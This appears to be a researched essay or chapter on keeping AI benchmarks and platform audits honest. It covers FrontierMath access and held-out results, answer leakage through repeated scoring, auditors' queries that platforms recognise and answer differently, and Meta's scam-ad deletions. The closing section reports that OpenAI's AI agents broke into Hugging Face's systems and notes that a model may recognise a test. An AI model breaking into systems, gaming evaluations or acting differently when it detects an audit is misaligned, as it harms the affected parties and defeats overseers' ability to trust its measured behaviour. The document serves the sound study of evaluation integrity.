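If nobody can reliably find or remove the contaminated questions, the remaining option is to keep writing new ones. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two public benchmarks that Singh discusses, regularly add questions from recent sources. A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Publishing the question later doesn't change this unless the developer trains the model further, but the next model will need newer questions.

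Testing a model only on questions written after its training ended requires an honest end date, and developers don't always give one. Lau and colleagues could not find it for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The date outsiders first got access to the model is a safer limit, though later updates to the model can move it. A recent question also isn't necessarily original, because an examiner may have adapted an old problem. And if the model can search the web during the test, it may find even new questions and their answers there.

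The harder problem is keeping the difficulty constant. Suppose one model scored 70 percent on the spring questions and a newer one scores 68 percent on the autumn questions. The newer model may be slightly worse, or the autumn questions may be harder. Repeating some spring questions in autumn would link the two sets, but those questions may have leaked in the meantime.

A better way to compare the difficulty of the two sets is to test an old, unchanged model whose training ended before either set existed. If its score falls from 60 percent on the spring set to 54 on the autumn set, the autumn questions are probably about 6 points harder for a model of that level. A newer model that scored less than 6 points lower in autumn than an earlier model did in spring is then probably the better of the two. The method needs large sets, because even with 500 questions in each, the 95% interval for that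 fall runs from about 0 to 12 points. The old model must also be capable enough for its score to reflect a change in difficulty, which GPT-2 was not on arithmetic. Testing people on both sets avoids the need for a capable old model, but it is slow when each question takes an expert several hours.

Some benchmarks generate replacement questions from a template, for example by inserting new numbers into the same arithmetic problem. This takes almost no effort and keeps the difficulty nearly constant. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that such questions cover only a tiny part of the subject. A model that has learned the template may also do well on every version. More varied questions reduce that risk but make it harder to know whether two sets are equally difficult.

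Good new questions are also expensive. Even GSM1k's grade-school problems cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each one in the final set. SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 reviews by engineers and still contained at least 82 faulty tasks. A benchmark that replaces its questions every few months has less time and money to check each one, so it may have less contamination but more errors of the kind that OpenZeppelin reported.

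Zhang and colleagues kept their questions private so that they would stay useful for longer. To let others eventually check the work, they promised to publish the questions by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models scored at least 95 percent. Testing a commercial model required sending the questions to the company that ran it, so they also held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked.

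## Private AI tests that reach the developer

Private questions such as those in GSM1k can still reach the developer of the model being tested. The developer may see them when a tester sends them to its servers, get them from the benchmark's maker, or learn about them from a series of scores. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its maker has published how many of the problems the benchmark's funder could see.

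### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original problems to the test, and the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

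OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has access to them and their solutions. For a set of 50 that was still unfinished at the time, however, OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

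Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November release but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

These facts came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says that contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems even by email. Many did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding, as Fortune (2025) also reported. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had not done so consistently.

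Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. No public evidence contradicts this, and access alone does not show misuse. But one contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers do not always notice what is in their training data.

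Several people on the forum worried more about another use, in which a company that holds the answers scores every experimental version of a model and keeps the changes that raise the score. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that this makes it easier to improve a model than if Epoch tested only finished ones. A promise not to train on the problems would not clearly forbid this use, because the problems don't have to enter the training data.

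### Results on the problems OpenAI could not see

A held-out set, kept from the developer, can show whether access to the other problems made a difference. In January 2025, Besiroglu wrote as if FrontierMath already had one, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer thought OpenAI's o3 score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes him as saying that Epoch would choose the held-out problems at random from a larger batch. Random selection makes it likely that the held-out problems are about as hard as the rest.

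When Epoch AI later tested OpenAI's models itself, its results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power. It had also tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had most of the benchmark's private problems when Epoch tested the model. Tiers 1–3 ranged from hard undergraduate problems to early research, and OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Tier 4 consisted of short research projects by professors and postdocs. OpenAI had 28 of its 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20.

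The table combines those results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model and tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
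| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see (middle column) than on those it couldn't. If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, the models should have done better on the problems it could see. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had adapted to those problems.

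That is correct, but the result is also not strong evidence that access had no effect. By Fisher's exact test, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so the held-out problems were probably easier for these models. That difference could hide a modest benefit from access. The three Tier 4 results are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same 48 problems.

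Epoch could separate difficulty from access by comparing OpenAI's model with models from companies that had seen neither group of problems. Suppose a Google model scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems than on the others, and an OpenAI model scored only 10 points higher. The 20-point difference would suggest that access had helped OpenAI's model.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch does not consider this gap statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. OpenAI also had the wording of the 53 held-out problems in those tiers, so the comparison can only measure the effect of having the solutions.

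### The corrected problems and the scores of September 2026

On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians reviewed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public.

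A developer that can see the answers can therefore help to improve a test, but it may check an answer more carefully when its own model was marked wrong. If only the errors found this way were corrected, the new scores would be biased in the developer's favour. Epoch's wider review reduces this risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent for the new model, compared with 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. 量子位 adds that Astra also solved the only remaining problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch now considers the tier saturated.

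OpenAI's announcement gives a single score for the tier, and Epoch's description of the corrected set does not state how many problems OpenAI can see. But the earlier numbers allow a rough estimate of how Astra did on the held-out problems. Epoch removed seven of the 48 private problems, leaving 41, and Astra's score of 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of them. Even if all seven removed problems had been held out, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12. This assumes that the score covers all 41 problems and that OpenAI has not since received the held-out ones.

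So OpenAI's copy of the solutions cannot explain most of Astra's score. A small advantage from having them would be almost impossible to detect because the model now misses only one problem in 41.

### Questions that pass through the developer's servers

Most leading commercial models run only on computers controlled by their developers or by cloud companies, which can record every question a tester sends. The tester can keep the correct answers private, but the model's answers are also on those computers, and some will be correct.

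Epoch took this risk with its most closely guarded problems. When GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy were available only through web apps, Epoch ran all 48 private Tier 4 problems by hand in those apps. This sent the 20 held-out problems through OpenAI's service. Epoch still held the solutions, but OpenAI could now see the questions if it looked. The same is true of any private benchmark once it has been run on a developer's servers.

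Developers can promise not to store the questions. OpenAI offers "Zero Data Retention" to eligible customers who connect to its models by software, and Astra supports it. Such a promise can be legally binding if it is in a contract, but the customer can't see whether the company has deleted anything.

Google used a stricter procedure for its AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating AI agents. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workspaces during the test. This kept the problems from the people who could act on them, although Epoch still had to trust Google not to read its own records later. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, but the score is hard to compare with others because the system had no limit on computing, whereas Epoch's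 usual tests set one.

When a developer publishes its model, the tester can run it outside the developer's servers. For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. Epoch first checked on public benchmarks that the model performed as well there as on DeepSeek's own servers. Fireworks had so many technical errors that Epoch used a random 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and retried each problem until an attempt finished. The smaller sample makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. Fireworks could also have stored the problems, but it had less reason to want them than DeepSeek did.

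### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests and competitions, names its question sets according to their exposure to this risk. In each puzzle of its ARC-AGI-2 test, a system sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. The public, semi-private and private evaluation sets have 120 puzzles each and are meant to be about equally hard.

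| Set | Who can see the puzzles | What a score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Progress during development, though the system may have trained on the puzzles |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers receive the puzzles during a test | A comparison of commercial models, if the companies don't store or use the puzzles |
| Private | ARC Prize and the competition's host, which runs entries without internet access | Performance on unseen puzzles, but only for systems that entrants can hand over and run on limited hardware |

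The private set gives the most trustworthy score, but most leading commercial models have no score on it because their developers don't hand over the models. Readers who want to know how good the best models are have to use the semi-private scores and accept the extra risk.

A record of a test can reveal more than its questions. The newer ARC-AGI-3 uses games whose rules the system has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept compact notes on the objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in each game. A developer that stored such notes from a hidden game would have a description of the game and part of a solution, though ARC Prize does not suggest that OpenAI did this.

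### What a series of scores reveals

Scores can reveal a hidden test's answers even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer may submit answers as often as it likes and see the total score each time. It answers "yes" to everything and scores 53. Then it changes only the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 54, the right answer is "no", and if it falls to 52, the right answer is "yes". By repeating this for each of the other questions, the developer knows every answer after 101 submissions and can score 100.

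Few developers would do this deliberately, but choosing a model version by its score on the hidden questions leaks information in a milder form. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70 percent of all such questions correctly. On 100 hidden questions, some versions will score higher than others by luck alone. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 78 percent on average. The company may honestly choose and announce that version, but the version will still get only about 70 percent on a fresh sample.

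Limiting the number of submissions only partly solves the problem. With only five versions, the best score would still average about 75 percent, and with 20 versions and 1,000 hidden questions, it would average about 73. The most reliable solution is to keep a second hidden set and score only the final choice on it. For example, ARC Prize's 2025 competition showed entrants their semi-private scores during the contest and used the private set for the final ranking.

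Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed another solution in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has practice questions of the same kind as the hidden ones. Each time it submits a version, a program compares the practice score with the hidden score. If the two are close, the program returns the practice score, which the developer already knew. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise added.

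Suppose the program treats scores within about 5 points of each other as close. If a version gets 71 percent on the practice questions and 74 on the hidden ones, the program reports 71, so the developer never learns that the version was lucky on the hidden questions. If a version gets 85 percent on the practice questions and 72 on the hidden ones, the program reports a score near 72, such as 73, which warns the developer that the practice score is misleading. The program also varies the 5-point limit randomly and stops after a certain number of these warnings.

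Dwork and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50 percent except by chance. When they used an ordinary hidden set repeatedly, a worthless classifier appeared to score clearly above 50 percent, while their method correctly reported about 50 percent. But the method needs a large hidden set. In a test with 41 problems, a single answer changes the score by 2.4 points, and noise large enough to hide one answer would also hide many real differences between models.

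The effect has usually been much smaller than these examples suggest. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one hidden test set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two scores were usually close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

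Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they report that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on one of them, ImageNet. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. Models that had improved on the old test had improved even more on the new one, which would be surprising if the gains had come from adapting to the old test images.

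The effect was probably small partly because different versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores vary less by luck than in the example with 20 independent versions. Those image tests also had many thousands of items, and most Kaggle entrants were not trying to extract the answers. The findings are therefore less reassuring for a test with 41 or 120 questions, especially when a company has billions of dollars at stake.

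### Tests without an answer key and sealed computing

Epoch has since built a mathematics test that does not depend on secret answers. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Astra solved two, and the four other models tested solved none. With a budget of $300 per problem, a full test can cost about $20,000 per model.

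No developer could have trained on a complete solution to a problem still open at the time, so using open problems removes the main advantage of access to the test. But the problems are public, and a company could spend far more than $300 on one of them, find a proof and train its next model on it. The test also suits only subjects in which a computer can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, which excludes most ordinary work.

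A more general remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The developer and the tester first agree on a program to run the test. The chip produces a signed hash of the program that was loaded, much like the hashes that Colorado's counties publish before their election audits. Once both sides have checked the hash, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The program decrypts them inside the sealed area and releases only the result.

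Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such a system for *Attestable Audits* and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model in it. The trial showed that the method can work and can give outsiders a verifiable record of the test behind a score. But the model and the benchmarks were already public, so the trial did not show that a leading developer would trust the system with its most valuable model, or that the system could withstand a determined attack. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. A series of scores can still leak information even when the computer is sealed, so the tester has to limit the number of runs.

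Secrecy also makes it harder to find faults in the test. In January 2026, Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions. On one, its grading program had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI models, and Epoch could correct their scores because it still had those answers. Nobody could have done this in a sealed test that released only a total score. The two sides could agree beforehand to let a neutral reviewer read a random sample of the answers, but the reviewer would then know some of the questions.

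## Online platforms that can recognise an auditor's queries

In a black-box audit of an online platform, the auditor sends inputs to the platform's system and sees only the outputs. The audit sample is the system's decisions about her queries, and the population is every decision it makes about its users. If the platform can tell her queries from those of its users, it can answer hers differently. It can do this when a query arrives, rather than preparing in advance like a developer that has a benchmark's questions.

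### A lender that looks fair

Auditors often use black-box audits to look for unequal treatment of groups such as men and women. A common measure is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a favourable decision:

gap = share of group A with a favourable decision − share of group B with a favourable decision

A system has demographic parity if the gap is zero. The measure depends only on the outcomes, not on whether the decisions were correct. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that this makes it the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate.

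Suppose an online lender approves 60 percent of men's applications and 40 percent of women's. An auditor submits 1,000 realistic applications, half from each sex. If the lender treats them like any others, she should find a gap of about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 26. If it recognises them, it can approve another 100 of the women's applications, and the gap disappears from her results.

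| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's real customers | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Audit, no queries recognised | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 20 points |
| Audit, half of the queries recognised | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 10 points |
| Audit, all queries recognised | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0 points |

The formula for a leak applies here too. The auditor will on average measure a gap of g(1 − kr), where g is the real gap, k is the share of queries that the platform recognises and r is the share of the gap that it removes from those queries. The office staff at least corrected the files on the leaked list, whereas the lender's changed answers don't help any real customer.

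### Why a public yardstick gives no protection

The auditor needs to know whether the platform's answers are fair and whether they are honest, meaning that users would get the same answers. She can't see what users get, so she has to judge honesty from what she already knows about the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this knowledge the auditor's prior, and define it as the set of models she could reasonably expect the platform to use. For example, she would not expect a competent lender to refuse most applicants with high incomes and no debts.

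In one version of the audit, the auditor sends all her queries at once. The platform works out its ordinary answers, changes some of them to close the fairness gap, and sends back the result. She then checks whether the answers are fair and whether they fit her prior.

They assume that an honest platform always fits the prior, so the auditor never wrongly accuses one. They also assume that at least one model that fits the prior is fair, because otherwise the auditor would know that the platform was unfair without asking it anything.

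Their Theorem 3.2 states that a platform that knows the prior can always pass both checks. The platform already knows the definition of fairness, so if it also knows which models the auditor would find plausible, it can answer her queries with one that is both plausible and fair. Such a model exists by the second assumption. The result holds regardless of the number of queries or the size of the gap among real users.

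The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result undermines several natural ways to run an audit. An auditor might compare the platform's answers with a public dataset or model, but the platform can consult these too. In an earlier method by Yan and Zhang, the platform tells the auditor beforehand what type of model it uses, so the platform knows her prior exactly. Another method, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, builds the prior from queries to the platform's own model, so the platform again knows it exactly.

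### What private labels can catch

The auditor can instead collect her own cases with known correct answers and keep those answers private. She then treats the platform as dishonest if it gets too many of them wrong.

Suppose the lender's auditor based her 1,000 applications on people who had borrowed elsewhere, and knows which of them repaid. The lender's ordinary model misjudges 15 percent of the applications. If the lender changes 100 answers without regard to which were right, about 85 correct answers become wrong and 15 wrong ones become correct, so the error rate rises from 15 to 22 percent. The auditor's limit on errors therefore also limits how much of the gap the lender can hide.

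| Highest error rate the auditor accepts | Answers the lender can change | Gap it can hide | Gap the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 100 | 20 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 71 | 14 points | 6 points |
| 17% | 28 | 6 points | 14 points |
| 15% | 0 | 0 points | 20 points |

She can't just choose the strictest limit, because with 1,000 applications and a limit of 16 percent, an honest lender with this model would fail nearly one audit in five by chance. More applications would reduce that risk, but she would still have to guess how accurate an honest lender's model should be. A dishonest lender can do better than the table shows if it changes only borderline decisions, which were nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

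Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the probability that an auditor catches a platform that makes the smallest change needed to look fair. This probability depends on the number of queries and on the ratio of two distances. The first is how far the auditor's own labels are from the nearest fair set of answers. The second is her tolerance, which is how far the platform's answers can be from her labels before she stops believing the platform.

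If the labels are perfectly fair, the first distance is zero and she never catches the platform. For example, if women in her data repaid as often as men, many of the lender's refusals to women would be mistakes, and approving those women would bring its answers closer to her labels. If the two distances are equal, she catches every manipulation, because no fair set of answers is within her tolerance. But she would also reject a lender that really was fair, which breaks the second assumption.

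The paper's formula for the cases in between has a sign error from the last step of the proof, and can give probabilities above 1. The minimum detection rate derived from the formula is therefore also wrong. With the sign corrected, 1,000 queries would catch about half of manipulating platforms when the first distance is 5 percent of the second, and about 95 percent when it is 9 percent.

Even the corrected figures are probably too optimistic. The calculation treats all models that fit the prior as equally likely. With 1,000 queries, nearly all such models are close to the edge of the auditor's tolerance, where a tiny change is enough for the auditor to detect them. A platform with an accurate model is probably well within the tolerance and can manipulate more without being detected.

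### The gaps that platforms could hide in experiments

The experiments in the same paper used two datasets. The first comes from 2018 US Census data for Minnesota. The model predicted whether a person aged 16 to 90 had a job, and the researchers compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The model predicted traits such as whether the person was smiling, and the researchers compared men and women.

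The study simulated a dishonest platform by taking four published methods for removing bias from a model and applying them only to the answers the auditor would see. A platform that applied the same methods to all its users would actually become fairer. The simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the methods could hide the original gap completely.

The researchers then set a limit on errors, equal to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for the task, and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiling, the gap that a platform could hide without exceeding the limit shrank towards zero. Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a tight limit. In the other three cases (another CelebA trait and two kinds of model on the employment data), a platform could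 still hide part of the gap at 5,000 queries.

That limit is strict, since an honest platform with a slightly less accurate model would exceed it. To avoid false accusations, a regulator would need a looser limit, and platforms could then hide larger gaps than in the experiments.

### Models that can fit any set of answers

A platform could also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* The platform must keep its answers to the auditor's queries the same, because she could ask them again. She knows what type of model it uses and can choose each query after seeing the previous answers.

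If a platform's model is simple, its answers to an auditor's queries limit what it can decide in other cases. For example, if a lender's only rule is a minimum income, it can't refuse someone who earns $40,000 and approve someone who earns $30,000. A few well-chosen queries will locate the minimum, and the lender then can't change its other decisions much without changing one of those answers. But if a model can fit any set of answers, its decision about one applicant doesn't limit what it can decide about the next.

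Godinot and colleagues proved that against models of this kind, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than picking them at random. The result also holds when the model fits the answers with a limited number of errors. In their experiments, models with greater capacity (roughly, the ability to fit even random labels) were easier to manipulate after a random audit.

Random sampling gives little protection here. Suppose the lender has 10,000 possible applicants, half of each sex, and the auditor checks 1,000 of them and finds no gap. The lender can keep those 1,000 decisions and introduce a 20-point gap among the other 9,000. The overall gap is then 18 points, and repeating the original queries will not reveal it. The researchers hoped their results would persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

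### Assumptions that may not hold

The 2025 paper considers the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform can identify every query and sees them all before answering any. In practice, auditors usually send queries one at a time, through a website or a software connection, so the platform must answer each one without knowing what the auditor will ask next. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that current practice requires regulators to notify platforms of an audit in advance, but cite no law for this.

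Good private labels may be harder to get in practice than in theory. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Content moderation cases may have no agreed answer, just as lawyers often disagree about whether a document is relevant. An honest platform may also make more errors than the auditor expects if her cases differ from the platform's ordinary ones.

Both papers cover yes-or-no decisions about two groups. Much of what people want to know about platforms, such as what a news feed shows them, doesn't fit that form. The two disputes below concern Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and neither is an exact case of the theorem.

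### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook in partnership with Meta. They gave a random group of users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed.

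Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. Around the election on 3 November, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the 2023 article did not report them. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

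If the measures caused that whole drop, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22 percent instead of 41. This estimate probably overcorrects, because the first 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, which would have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

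Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The original researchers stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

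There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study, and the election was an obvious reason for them. The random comparison is still valid for those three months. Whatever Meta's motives were, it is less reliable as an estimate for Facebook's ordinary feed, because the period wasn't typical.

Outsiders can't determine how much the measures mattered, because Meta has not published the full list of them or the dates they applied. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) uses a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write to describe 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced the visibility of posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew it on 30 November, reinstated it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, and ended it later that month. So at least one measure applied for only part of the experiment. Anyone with the original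 data could compare the weeks before the election with those after it, although the election would also have affected what people posted.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the outside researchers had full independence and received no payment from the company. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the researchers depended on what Meta let them see. A newer study raises a similar concern because, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), 12 of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees and every measurement took place inside Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

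### Scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library

The second dispute is about a sample that Meta knew regulators were using. Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of the advertisements on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching it for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make the company verify the identity of all its advertisers. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Interaksyon, uses internal documents to describe Meta's response.

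Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran these searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. According to the documents, one aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not introduce the verification rules.

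Meta later used the method in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, with keyword lists meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also automatically rechecked every ad that appeared in a new library search. An investigator's search could therefore lead Meta to remove some of the scams she was trying to count.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because this also removes them from the platforms. He said fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in the past year, and he disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

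Stone is right that the deletions removed real scams, but the deletions also made the searches a poor measure of how many scams remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches return nothing while 95 percent of the scams are still running. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a wider improvement because it doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords. However, the figure comes from Meta, and people may report fewer ads for other reasons.

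### Comparing the audit with what users receive

One remedy is to send queries that look like ordinary use, much as researchers sent laboratories disguised specimens. An auditor can also submit similar queries openly and compare the results. If the lender shows no gap on 1,000 open applications and a gap of 20 points on 1,000 disguised ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 29 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison can show an effect only if the platform fails to recognise some of the disguised queries. The comparison would be less useful for the Ad Library, where Meta's systems recheck whatever a search returns.

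Users can also donate records of the decisions or ads they received. These records show how the platform treated real people, so the auditor doesn't have to disguise anything. But volunteers may differ from other users, and a platform that could identify them might treat them better. Taiwan's government similarly set up a portal where citizens can report fraudulent ads, and it also developed its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms.

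A platform's internal logs cover far more cases than an auditor's queries. Meta's staff calculated, for example, that about 18 percent of the company's advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of its rules before the new law there, a figure no outsider could have got from keyword searches. Logs from before an audit was announced are especially useful because the platform had already made the decisions they record. It could still alter or omit entries, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recall that researchers once found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them.

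Auditors can use donated records to help check the logs by comparing logged decisions with users' own copies. But volunteers' records are not a random sample, so this check could miss changes to other users' entries.

Cryptographic methods can help show that the answers in an audit came from the model the platform claims to use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say these methods are more intrusive and technically restrictive than a black-box audit and have yet to be adopted. They also warn that a platform can change its model after any single audit, and recommend continuous checks. For studies like the one on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major algorithm changes. Platforms don't have to register changes that might affect such an experiment, even when researchers have registered its plan in advance, as they did for the Facebook study.

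### What EU law provides

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, allows more than black-box access. Under Article 37, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and may not undermine the audit. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. It also lets approved researchers request data to study serious risks to society.

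Article 39 requires these platforms to keep a public, searchable library of ads. When a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the library must stop showing the ad's content but keep a record of the removal and the reason. A regulator could use these records to see whether removals increased after its own searches, but not to find out how many scams the platform had missed.

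The law's effect depends partly on how auditors use this access. They can find the lender's gap by examining past decisions, but can still get misleading answers if they only send recognisable queries to the live system. Bagchi and colleagues think the Act could help researchers audit platforms independently if regulators enforce it properly. The European Commission has sent Meta a formal request for information about scam ads and how it manages them, and a spokesman told Reuters that there were "doubts about compliance".

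## Third-party audits of frontier AI: who learns the test, and when

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and examine AI models that the public can't use yet. The evaluators give models tasks to complete, read records of what models did during training, and talk to staff. They see a sample of the possible tasks, the records and the staff.

The company may learn what is in the audit sample, as KPMG did. The model may also recognise a test from the task, even if nobody at the company has seen it.

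### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies promised this access in September, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

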